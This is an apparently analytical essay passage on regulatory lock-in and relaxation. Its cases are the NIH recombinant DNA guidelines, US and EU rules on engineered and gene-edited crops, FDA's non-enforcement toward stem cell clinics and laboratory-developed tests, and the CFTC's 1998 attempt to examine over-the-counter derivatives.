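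The scientists kept some rules they could have removed. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that was still mandatory and still required advance review of certain experiments.

This pattern suggests that the evidence influenced the rules, though officials may have had other motives too. The largest exemption went to the organism that researchers had studied most closely. If NIH had only wanted to help industry, it would have had less reason to proceed strain by strain or to reject the voluntary code.

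### Why NIH could change course

NIH could act quickly because its rules were conditions on research grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, insisted on guidelines backed by NIH funding rather than a statute. In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed about the provisions, and no bill reached the floor of either house. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, it would have had to pass another law to relax them. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, had worried at Asilomar that strict recommendations would harden into legislation.

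A statute need not make rules hard to relax if it leaves the details to another body. In 1978, Britain made it a legal duty to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA experiments. It was still able to relax containment within a few years because an advisory committee worked out the containment levels.

NIH had a standing committee too. Under a procedure added in December 1978, anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee debated it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months.

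The people the rules restricted were also well placed to complain. Researchers sat on the committee and understood the evidence, and the July 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees at research institutions. Nobody had built a business that depended on the restrictions, so there was little of the investment that, in Coate and Morris's account, makes policies persist.

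These features made the rules easy to relax, whether or not that was wise. The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. It gained two lay members in 1976, and in 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 and reserved at least six places for people who knew about fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Because the rules relied on grants, they did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most companies complied voluntarily. A 1980 Senate bill would have required those outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

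Keeping the committee after relaxing the rules proved useful when new uses for the technology emerged. By 1990 it was reviewing an experiment that put recombinant genes into patients.

### Was the strict period worth it?

Some scientists hold that the guidelines set research back by years over a risk that proved small. The guidelines most affected work that needed P4, the maximum level of containment. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the work needed P4. Gilbert's rivals at Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by building the gene chemically, and they succeeded first. The guidelines burdened Gilbert's team, but bacteria were still producing human insulin by the end of that year. The total amount of research lost is unknown, because nobody recorded the experiments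 that researchers never attempted.

The critics have a strong case that the risk was overestimated. Talbot reported in 1983 that ten years of experiments, involving millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, had produced no demonstrated hazard. Containment might explain the safe record of the early years, but it explains the later record much less well, because NIH kept relaxing its containment requirements and no harm followed.

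Fredrickson objects to judging Asilomar by what people learned afterwards, which is a fair defence of the pause but a weaker one of the timetable. Scientists had some reassuring evidence about K-12 in February 1975, yet the guidelines of June 1976 were still strict, and 18 more months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the first revision. Consultation took up much of that time. NIH published one draft in September 1977 and another in July 1978, mailed the second to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. From 1979 NIH could amend its rules every three months, and it might have done so from the start if it had written the amendment procedure into the first version.

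Other critics object to what Asilomar left out. The organisers chose whom to invite, kept the programme mostly technical, and set aside the use of the technique in weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter, with molecular biologists among its signatories, arguing that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the pause should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that no ecologists with a global outlook had attended.

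In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried what the letter asked for. Its city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a community worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Wider participation would therefore probably not have changed the laboratory rules much. The omissions mattered more for uses outside the laboratory, where people had to live with the organisms, buy them and eat them.

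### Engineered crops in the United States

The United States regulated engineered crops without a new statute. The Coordinated Framework, which the White House published in 1986, divided biotechnology products among agencies that already had some relevant authority. The Food and Drug Administration became responsible for food, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself, and the Department of Agriculture for risks to other plants. Fredrickson notes, however, that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee set up to coordinate the agencies.

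Using old statutes saved time but tied oversight to tests Congress wrote for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture relied on laws against plant pests, so it reviewed an engineered plant mainly when a plant pest had supplied some of the DNA or helped to insert it. Most early crops met this test because developers moved genes into them with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Developers could avoid review if they shot DNA into cells with a gene gun and took none of it from a pest. In two later cases, the department's answer did not depend on whether the organism was likely to do harm. In 2011 it told the lawn-care company Scotts that a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass made with a gene gun and no pest DNA fell outside its rules. In 2016 it gave a similar answer about a mushroom altered by gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place.

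The department replaced the test in 2020 with rules that were based more on a plant's traits and exempted some changes that ordinary breeding could produce. In December 2024 a federal court struck down those rules, which restored the old test. American regulation is much less strict than European regulation, but it too has been hard to update.

Engineered varieties spread quickly in the meantime and came to cover more than 90 percent of American maize, soybean and cotton land. Farmers came to depend on a few herbicides that the crops could tolerate, and weeds evolved resistance to them. The United States thus gained evidence about the crops while its farming practice became harder to change.

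### Engineered crops in Europe

In 1990, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. The directive was process-based, meaning the method used to alter an organism determined whether it needed a risk assessment and official approval. A plant with an inserted gene needed approval even if breeders could have produced the same trait by crossing.

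Regulators approved several crops under this directive, but after October 1998 they approved no more until 2004. A group of national governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GMOs through the food chain. The BSE (mad cow disease) scandal had recently damaged trust in food regulators. No new finding of harm from an engineered crop explains the halt. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive, requiring monitoring after sale and limiting approvals to ten years. Approvals resumed slowly, and Europe's farmers have grown hardly any engineered crops apart from one insect-resistant maize.

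Meanwhile, the evidence on safety was mostly reassuring. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of EU-funded research from more than 130 projects and concluded that GMOs were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016, though it also described resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. All this evidence was public. Europe also learned from crops grown in other countries, so its own restrictions limited learning less than a worldwide halt would have.

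The law still became broader. Directive 2001/18 exempted mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades to cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals. Gene editing can also produce a mutation without adding foreign DNA, and its developers hoped the exemption would cover it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only older methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate edit therefore needed full GMO approval, while a plant with many unknown mutations from radiation did not. The judges were interpreting a 2001 text and had no power to update it for newer science.

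### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

The European Commission records that national governments asked for a study in 2019 and that the Commission published it in April 2021. The Commission proposed a law on gene-edited plants in July 2023, and Parliament and the governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules cover gene-edited plants. The Commission must also issue detailed rules on how to verify and authorise the plants before the new system can work.

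The law covers plants whose own DNA has been changed (targeted mutagenesis) or that have received DNA from a plant they could breed with (cisgenesis). According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, the law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority verifies this, growers and sellers may treat them like ordinary plants, except that the seed must be labelled and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need risk assessment, authorisation and GMO labelling.

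Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, presents the law as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them. The move is only partial. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law and, at Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate pathway and that disputes over patents continue.

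Opponents have already challenged the law in court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by the anti-GMO campaign group GMWatch, reports that the EU courts published two challenges on 23 September 2026. Slovakia brought one, and the German organic breeding association Dottenfelder Bio-Saat brought the other with several other parties. If either succeeds in annulling the law, gene-edited plants will stay under the 2001 directive.

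### Why the European rules lasted

The European rules were harder to relax than the NIH guidelines had been. They were legislation, so changing them required a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and a sufficient majority of governments. No standing committee could exempt a class of plants as evidence came in. Some of the firms that wanted looser rules also gave up on Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

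Other businesses had meanwhile come to rely on the rules. Organic growers and sellers of GM-free food use the labelling and separation requirements to keep their products distinct. A second GMWatch report, *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, lists breeders, food processors and traders among the coalition behind the private challenge. This resembles the mechanism in Coate and Morris.

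GMWatch instead says engineered crops are scarce in Europe because consumers and the market did not want them. If that is right, repealing the law in 2005 might have changed little about what farmers planted. GMWatch's explanation also complicates any claim that the rules were locked in. Many Europeans object to engineered crops because they oppose corporate control over seed or prefer natural food, and safety studies do not answer those objections. If voters want a rule for those reasons, its persistence after the safety evidence improved does not mean it is locked in. NIH had an easier task because its guidelines dealt with laboratory accidents, and evidence about K-12 directly addressed that risk.

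Gene-edited plants are a better test, because the officials in charge wanted a change. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the existing law no longer suited these plants, but looser rules will take effect in 2028 at the earliest, seven years later. By comparison, after the Falmouth consensus of June 1977, NIH took 18 months to issue the first revision of its guidelines and four years to exempt E. coli K-12.

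## Stem cell clinics and laboratory tests: rules that were not enforced

NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has twice declined to enforce rules that it said already applied, a practice called enforcement discretion. In 2017 it gave sellers of unapproved stem cell products three years to work out whether they needed approval and to begin trials. For almost half a century from 1976, it also did not regulate most tests that laboratories design and run in-house.

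### A grace period for stem cell clinics

Doctors have long used stem cells from blood and bone marrow to treat leukaemia. The clinics that worried FDA sell less established treatments. They typically take fat or bone marrow from a patient, concentrate the cells and inject them into a painful joint, though some also advertise treatments for Alzheimer's disease or autism. The Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025) explains the rules, which date from 2001. A clinic can avoid drug approval if, among other conditions, it barely processes the cells and uses them for the function they already had in the body. Otherwise the product is normally a drug, and the seller must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective.

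In November 2017 FDA published guidance on where it drew this line and said it would generally not enforce the approval requirement for 36 months. The policy excluded products with reported safety problems. During the pandemic FDA extended the period to 31 May 2021 (RAPS, *Six more months tacked onto regenerative medicine enforcement date*). Selling an unapproved product remained illegal throughout, but some sellers evidently did not understand this. Eglovitch (2021), in *FDA disappointed with slow uptake of approvals for stem cell therapies*, reports that Wilson Bryan, who ran FDA's cell therapy office, was still correcting the misunderstanding after the period had ended.

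Few firms used the time as FDA had hoped. In December 2018 the agency said that only "a few sponsors" had come forward (quoted in FDA Law Blog, 2019, *FDA is discouraged by dearth of HCT/P manufacturers that have reached out*). Six months later responses were still slower than expected, and FDA began offering firms a quick, non-binding opinion on how it would classify their products (Brennan, 2019, *Slower Than Expected*). Many firms asked for one, but most of the products FDA assessed this way needed approval (The Niche, 2021, *New data on stem cell clinics, INDs, & more including from FDA*). By June 2021, Bryan said, very few firms had taken the necessary steps. FDA never disclosed the number, and no clinic had won approval for a stem cell product by that September (Perrone, 2021, *U.S. stem cell clinics boomed while FDA paused crackdown*).

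### Counting the clinics

The government kept no count of the clinics. The best figures come from the bioethicist Leigh Turner, who made the 2016 count with the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler.

| Date of count | Businesses | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 351 | 570 |
| March 2017 | 432 | 716 |
| 2019 | 748 | 1,263 |
| March 2021 | 1,480 | 2,754 |

For the 2016 count, Turner and Knoepfler searched the internet by keyword for companies that advertised stem cell treatments directly to consumers. Knoepfler (2016), in *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry*, says they focused on businesses that, as far as they could tell, lacked FDA approval. MinnPost's *Hundreds of US clinics promote unproven stem cell therapies* (2016) reports that they thought their total was probably too low. Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, used more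 search terms over five years, scanned Google Maps, set up alerts for new businesses and read the companies' websites. Both counts measure advertising, so they do not show how many patients the clinics treated.

The wider search explains some of the increase. Turner attributes much of the rest to real growth, because many of the businesses had announced that they were opening or adding stem cells to their services. But the industry was already growing before the grace period. Knoepfler and Turner found in *The FDA and the US direct-to-consumer marketplace for stem cell interventions* that the number of new businesses with websites at least doubled on average every year from 2009 to 2014, and that 90 to 100 more appeared each year from 2014 to 2016.

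If businesses had kept appearing at that later rate, there would have been about 810 to 860 by March 2021. Continued growth at the percentage rate between the 2016 and 2017 counts would have produced about 930. Turner found roughly 550 more than the higher figure, though better searching accounts for an unknown share of those. The grace period probably encouraged new sellers, as Turner believes, but it did not cause all of the fourfold increase. FDA had also done little to enforce the rules before 2017, so the formal announcement may have mattered less than the low risk of punishment before, during and after the grace period.

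### What the wait revealed about harm

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions Highlight Need for Greater FDA* (2021) is the fullest collection of injuries. Pew is a research and advocacy organisation that wanted stricter enforcement and helped to pay for Turner's 2021 count. It found reports of 360 people harmed between 2004 and September 2020. The harms included serious infections, tumours and nine cases of partial or complete blindness, and Pew counted 20 deaths in its review of published reports. Because the cases span 16 years, they cannot show whether the grace period made injuries more common.

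Only five of the 360 cases came from the FDA's adverse event database. Drug manufacturers and hospitals must report complications to the FDA, but individual doctors don't have to. Pew thought sellers of unapproved treatments were especially unlikely to report them voluntarily.

Two-thirds of the cases, 242, came from one study of a single insurer's records. Of the osteoarthritis patients who received stem cell treatment, 8 percent had problems afterward, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Must Stamp Out Sales of Illegal Regenerative Medicine Products* (2021). Patients who received steroid or fluid injections instead were about a quarter as likely to have problems. The patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the study produced a rate and a comparison, which scattered injury reports cannot, and it was possible only because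 the insurer had kept systematic records for its own purposes.

The clinics could have collected better evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. California Stem Cell Treatment Ctr* (2024) describes two California clinics whose founders had treated thousands of patients as "patient-funded investigational research". One treatment typically cost $8,900, and twelve cost $41,500. When the FDA inspected the clinics in 2017, it found they had not properly documented adverse events.

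### Seven years in court

The FDA sued the California clinics in 2018. The clinics had removed fat from patients, broken it down with enzymes, spun and filtered it, and injected the remaining concentrate of cells and debris. The trial judge agreed with the clinics that this was the practice of medicine, which states regulate, not drug manufacturing. The judge also held that their same-day treatments fell within an exception for surgeons who remove tissue and put it back in the same operation.

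The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in September 2024. It held that the mixture was a drug because the clinics intended it to treat disease. The surgical exception turned on what the clinics had removed. The clinics said they had removed stem cells and then put them back. The court agreed with FDA that they had removed fat and injected something different. FDA exempts operations that return what was removed because they carry only the usual risks of surgery, and heavy processing adds others.

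Two other appeals courts had already ruled for FDA in similar cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear the California clinics' appeal on 14 October 2025, more than seven years after FDA sued (SCOTUSblog, *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). FDA kept its legal authority despite the delay, but it was using that authority against one company at a time in an industry of more than a thousand companies. During the grace period it sent 14 warning letters, 24 less formal letters and notices to another 400 businesses. Turner found that most of the businesses kept selling after the period ended. FDA was still sending individual warnings in 2026, including one in August to the Arizona company named in its *R3 Medical Companies* (2026).

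### From tolerated sales to state laws

The clinics' equipment and premises would do little to make them hard to close or convert. Fewer than a quarter of the businesses Turner found presented themselves mainly as stem cell or regenerative medicine clinics. The others included pain clinics, chiropractors and spas that could drop the treatments and stay in business. Laertis Ikonomou, a stem cell researcher, told Perrone that the clinics' approach was to sell until FDA got serious and then take down the website.

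State governments, however, have begun to side with the clinics. Florida's law took effect in July 2025 and followed a similar Utah law of 2024, according to Fuerst Ittleman David & Joseph's *Florida's New Stem Cell Laws*. The Florida law lets physicians give stem cell treatments without FDA approval for orthopaedics, wound care and pain. These uses cover the core of the market, since 85 percent of the businesses in Turner's 2021 count advertised pain relief. The statute, in the Florida Senate's *Stem cell therapy* (2025), requires accredited suppliers, a notice in advertisements and signed patient consent, but does not require physicians to report patient outcomes.

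Wyoming passed its Stem Cell Freedom Act unanimously, and K2 Radio's *Wyoming stem cell law* lists Texas and Montana among the states moving in the same direction. The Niche's *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026) objects that doctors who follow the state law may still be breaking federal law. The appeals court rulings support that objection, but they do not require state medical boards to help the FDA. The Los Angeles Times' *After the FDA delayed enforcement of stem cell clinics, unlicensed operators poured* (2021) reports that California's board, which had no such law to contend with, received 33 complaints about stem cell treatments from 2018 to 2021 and disciplined nobody.

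The clinics' lobbying is unlikely to explain all of these laws, even though they look like political entrenchment. Florida and Texas have many clinics, but Wyoming is a tiny market, and a unanimous vote there suggests that voters like the treatments or at least that few people oppose them. Turner thinks the number of advertisements may have made the treatments seem routine and credible. If so, the years of tolerance helped create the public support that now makes enforcement harder.

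### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, unlike a test kit, which a manufacturer sells to many laboratories, often after FDA review. When Congress expanded FDA's powers over medical devices in 1976, the agency considered laboratory-developed tests to be devices too, but chose not to enforce most of the requirements for them. This was a sensible use of limited staff because most of these tests were fairly simple, and hospital laboratories ran them in small numbers for their own patients.

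The policy had no end date and no limit on size, so it continued to apply as the industry changed. By the 2010s, companies were collecting samples from all over the country and sending them to a single laboratory for genetic tests that guided cancer treatment or screened pregnancies. A company could often avoid FDA review by selling a test as a service instead of a kit, so the exemption also shaped how companies did business. In 2024, FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 of these tests. It had no exact count because laboratories were not required to report their tests to the agency.

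FDA tried several times to end or narrow the policy. In 1997 it regulated some of the ingredients that laboratories buy to build tests, and asserted authority over the tests themselves but did not use it. In 2006 it drafted guidance for overseeing tests that combine several measurements through an algorithm, but never completed it. In 2014 it published a draft plan to regulate most laboratory-developed tests according to their risk, then dropped the plan after the 2016 election. Congress later considered the VALID Act, which would have created a new system for regulating all diagnostic tests, but left it out of the major health and spending bills of 2022.

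Evidence of problems came mostly from outside FDA. Theranos, a company that claimed to run many tests on a few drops of blood, sold its tests as laboratory-developed. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed its failures in 2015 with help from former employees. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that positive results from prenatal screening for several rare conditions were usually wrong. FDA published 20 case studies of faulty or unproven tests in 2015, which the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional body, disputed. No one could tell from these cases how common such failures were, and there was no list of tests from which to draw a fair sample.

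### How dependence became an argument against the rule

FDA proposed a rule in October 2023, and published the final version in May 2024, that would have ended its general policy of non-enforcement over four years. Hospitals and laboratories warned that the cost of compliance would force them to drop tests that patients needed, especially for rare diseases. FDA accepted much of this argument, and the final rule largely spared tests already on the market from premarket review, as long as laboratories did not change them significantly.

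FDA would therefore have reviewed new tests more strictly than the 80,000 it had never examined. The concession kept good tests from disappearing, but it also protected bad ones, because decades of non-enforcement had left FDA unable to tell them apart.

The laboratories' trade association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued anyway. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. The judge held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, and that Congress had set up a separate system for overseeing laboratories. The judge also counted longstanding industry practice against FDA's claim. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

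The judge thought the statute clear and might have ruled the same way in 1980, so the delay was not the main reason FDA lost. But it did weaken FDA's position, because the practice the judge cited had grown up while FDA was not enforcing its rules. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so an earlier rule would have been reviewed under a standard more favorable to FDA. The stem cell cases show that an agency can leave its rules unenforced and still keep its authority. In those cases FDA was regulating a physical mixture that the statute plainly covered.

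### The case for leaving laboratories alone

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to employ qualified staff, undergo inspections and show that the tests they develop measure accurately. The law does not require them to show that the results are useful for assessing a patient's health, or to get a test approved before its first use. New York State, however, reviews many of these tests before laboratories may use them on samples from its residents.

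Defenders argue that this is enough and that flexibility saves lives. A hospital laboratory can adapt a test when researchers discover a new mutation, or offer one for a disease too rare to interest a manufacturer. The evidence on accuracy partly supports them. In 2018 pathologists compared thousands of results from laboratories that had tested standard samples for mutations in three cancer genes. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved kits were both more than 97 percent accurate. This is good evidence about a few well-understood tests, but not about the thousands of others that no one has compared.

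The defenders' best example is Covid-19. After the government declared an emergency in early February 2020, laboratories needed FDA's authorisation to use their own tests for the virus. FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 4 February, but a faulty component made it unreliable in many public health laboratories. Hospital and university laboratories that could have helped were still waiting for permission. On 29 February FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests once they had checked them, provided they applied for authorisation within 15 days. The earlier requirement had delayed testing by several weeks at the start of the epidemic.

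FDA officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories had problems with the test's design or validation. The share was probably higher than in normal times because laboratories were working in a hurry. Even so, FDA learned more about the quality of these tests from a few months of compulsory submissions than from years of leaving laboratories alone, and the policy of 29 February let it do so without stopping the testing.

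### Why nobody supplied the evidence

The stem cell grace period relied on clinics to produce evidence that could hurt their business. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer for clinics and a former FDA attorney, told Perrone that the approval process required a million dollars' worth of toxicology and animal studies just to show safety. A clinic that paid for such studies might learn that its product did not work, while its competitors went on selling theirs. FDA had threatened to enforce the rules later, but given its record, clinics had little reason to believe it. By contrast, NIH had paid for risk experiments itself and required data from researchers.

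Firms do approach FDA when they need something from it. AATB, the trade association for American tissue banks, reports that annual requests for FDA's opinion on how it would classify a product rose from 11 in 2020 to 145 in 2023. Tissue banks wanted these opinions partly to obtain billing codes. The increase suggests that payment motivated firms more than FDA's invitation had, although most of these firms are not the clinics that ignored the grace period, and the figures may leave out the quick opinions FDA offered earlier.

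FDA could have asked for information without demanding approval. Its 2014 plan for laboratory tests would have required laboratories to notify the agency of each test and report serious problems, but this requirement was part of a much larger and more contested programme and failed with it. The reporting requirements in the final rule were also lost with the rest of the rule. Its first stage, which required laboratories to report harmful malfunctions and keep records of complaints, would have begun on 6 May 2025, five weeks after the judge struck the rule down. For stem cells, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could exempt some products from approval but require sellers to notify FDA and submit data on safety and effectiveness.

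Such a duty would require staff as well as a statute. AATB says that as classification requests increased, FDA gave the group answering them no extra resources, and that the group's replies became slower.

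## Over-the-counter derivatives, 1989 to 2010

FDA waited for stem cell clinics to volunteer evidence, and few did. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American agency that regulates futures contracts, directly asked the over-the-counter derivatives industry for evidence. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of copper. It is over-the-counter if the parties arrange it privately instead of trading on an exchange. Within months of the request, Congress suspended the CFTC's power to write rules on these contracts. In 2000 it put most of them outside the CFTC's authority. It reversed that decision in 2010, after a financial crisis in which the contracts played a disputed part.

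### Swaps, notional value and clearing

The most common over-the-counter derivative is the interest-rate swap. Suppose a company owes $100 million at a variable rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank 5 percent a year on $100 million and to receive the variable rate on the same amount. If the variable rate is 6 percent, the bank pays the company the difference of $1 million a year, which covers the loan interest above 5 percent. If the rate is 4 percent, the company pays the bank $1 million. The $100 million is the swap's notional value, which the parties use to calculate the payments but never exchange.

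Notional value therefore overstates what is at risk. If the variable rate stays at 6 percent and the swap has three years to run, the company can expect to receive about $3 million, which is roughly what it would lose if the bank failed. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) makes a similar adjustment for the whole market. Dealers had reported swaps and interest-rate options with a notional value of $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, and auditors thought the market value of such contracts was about 3 percent of notional value, or some $860 billion. The gap between notional value and the amount at risk can be much smaller for a credit default swap, in which the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults, because the seller may then owe most of the notional value.

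Losses can spread when these contracts form a chain. Suppose Bank C owes Bank B $3 million on one swap, and Bank B owes Bank A $3 million on another. If C fails, B loses $3 million and may be unable to pay A. Under central clearing, a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides of every trade. B's two positions then cancel out, C owes the clearing house, and the clearing house owes A. The clearing house protects itself by collecting each member's losses daily and holding a deposit, called margin, against further losses. If C's losses exceed its margin, the surviving members share the remaining losses. Futures exchanges already worked this way. But clearing concentrates risk in one institution, which regulators then have to supervise closely.

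### An exemption that kept swaps private

American law required futures contracts to trade on a regulated exchange. Swaps do much the same job as futures, so the banks that sold them privately in the 1980s risked having a court rule that the swaps were illegal futures and refuse to enforce them. In 1989 the CFTC announced a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which it would leave a swap alone. The parties had to tailor the terms individually, and they could not use a clearing organisation or market the swap to the general public.

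In 1993 the CFTC used a new power from Congress to turn the safe harbour into a formal exemption. An exempt swap could not be one of a class of standardised, interchangeable contracts, or trade on a facility where many parties could accept one another's offers. Each party's creditworthiness also had to matter to the deal. This last condition ruled out clearing, because a clearing house takes over the risk that the other side will not pay.

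The CFTC wanted to prevent an unregulated exchange from developing under the exemption. But its conditions gave firms a legal reason to keep swaps private and uncleared, the arrangement in which one failure most easily causes another. The CFTC did invite applications to clear swaps on other terms, and the London Clearing House submitted one in 1998. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, reports concern that the exemption had kept the market from adopting clearing houses and other safety features of exchanges. The exemption had less influence over the contracts themselves. By 2000, according to Jickling, many swaps were standardised and traded like any other financial instrument. The market met only one of the exemption's four main conditions, the limit to institutions and very wealthy individuals.

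The exemption did not require anyone to keep records or report trades, although the CFTC retained its power to punish fraud. Some large dealers voluntarily sent the CFTC quarterly reports on their 20 biggest exposures, but with customers' names removed, so it could not tell from the reports whether several dealers were exposed to the same customer.

### The CFTC asks for evidence

In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a document that invites comment before an agency decides whether to propose a rule. In it the CFTC asked 75 questions, including who used swaps, whether traders could manipulate prices with them, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. The CFTC said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was as willing to loosen the exemption as to tighten it. Any new restriction would go through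 another round of comment and apply only to future contracts.

The CFTC gave several reasons for asking. The market had more than doubled since the end of 1994 and had attracted less experienced users. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, 58 percent of which involved concerns about how dealers had sold the product. About half of users believed dealers owed them a duty of care in at least some transactions, while two dealers' groups maintained each side was normally responsible for protecting its own interests. Barbara Holum, the only commissioner to dissent, agreed that reviewing the exemption was appropriate but thought the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

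The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded the same day. In their *Joint Statement*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" about the release, questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

Rubin and Greenspan had already objected in private. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* publishes handwritten notes of an April 1998 meeting. In them, Rubin describes the financial community as "petrified" and warns of uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. Greenspan worries that the business could flee to London and that regulators who began changing the rules would be unable to reverse what they had started. Nobody knows who took the notes or how closely they follow the speakers' words, but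 they are consistent with what the same officials said in public.

Greenspan and Levitt had earlier belonged to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. In 1994, GAO warned that 15 closely connected dealers handled most of the American market, that the failure of one could endanger others, and that no regulator could make dealers follow the existing guidelines on risk. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) quotes the group's reply to Congress, which defended waiting because the CFTC's authority to add conditions to its exemptions could "always be drawn upon" if they proved necessary. Four years later, three of the group's four members opposed a request for information about whether such conditions were needed.

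### The argument from legal uncertainty

The Treasury's case against the release was mainly legal. Hawke, its under secretary for domestic finance, presented it to a House committee in July 1998. Congress had broadened the law in 1974 so that almost anything, including an interest rate, could count as a commodity, but it had never defined a futures contract. Hawke said an "implicit consensus" had allowed the swaps market to grow for ten years without anyone deciding whether swaps were futures. The CFTC implied that many of them were by asking how it should regulate them. The risk was greatest for swaps based on shares or corporate bonds, because Congress had not allowed the CFTC to exempt futures of that kind. If those swaps were futures, they could be illegal, and a party that had lost money on one might persuade a court to cancel its debt.

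This is a clear case of legal reliance, one of the three channels of lock-in. Regulators had left a legal question open for a decade, and by 1998 firms had so many contracts outstanding that answering it had become risky. The CFTC promised to apply new rules only to future contracts, but this did not remove the risk, because the CFTC could not bind a court deciding what the existing law meant.

There was little evidence of actual disruption. Hawke had heard from firms that some business was moving abroad and that a software company had chosen to work in Britain because American regulation seemed unstable. Born testified the following week that her staff had seen no adverse effects on the market, and that officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve had been unable to cite any. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, raised a more basic objection in an email that the Project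 On Government Oversight also published. She wrote that if discussing rules could unsettle a market so badly, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

Congress could also have chosen a narrower remedy, declaring existing swaps valid whatever their legal classification and leaving the CFTC free to set conditions for new ones. The working group's report of November 1999, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, recommends a clause of this type, under which nobody could escape a losing contract merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Legal reliance justified protecting contracts that people had already signed, but not leaving future contracts unregulated.

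### Long-Term Capital Management and the moratorium

On the day of the concept release, Greenspan told a television interviewer that nobody would "know how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested". That test came within months, when Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund (a private, lightly regulated investment fund), nearly failed. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund lost almost 90 percent of its capital between January and September 1998. It had $28 of assets for every dollar of capital, along with derivatives that had a notional value of about $1.4 trillion, more than half of them over-the-counter. The Federal Reserve feared that a rushed sale of these positions would freeze markets, so it arranged for a group of creditors to rescue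 the fund with $3.6 billion.

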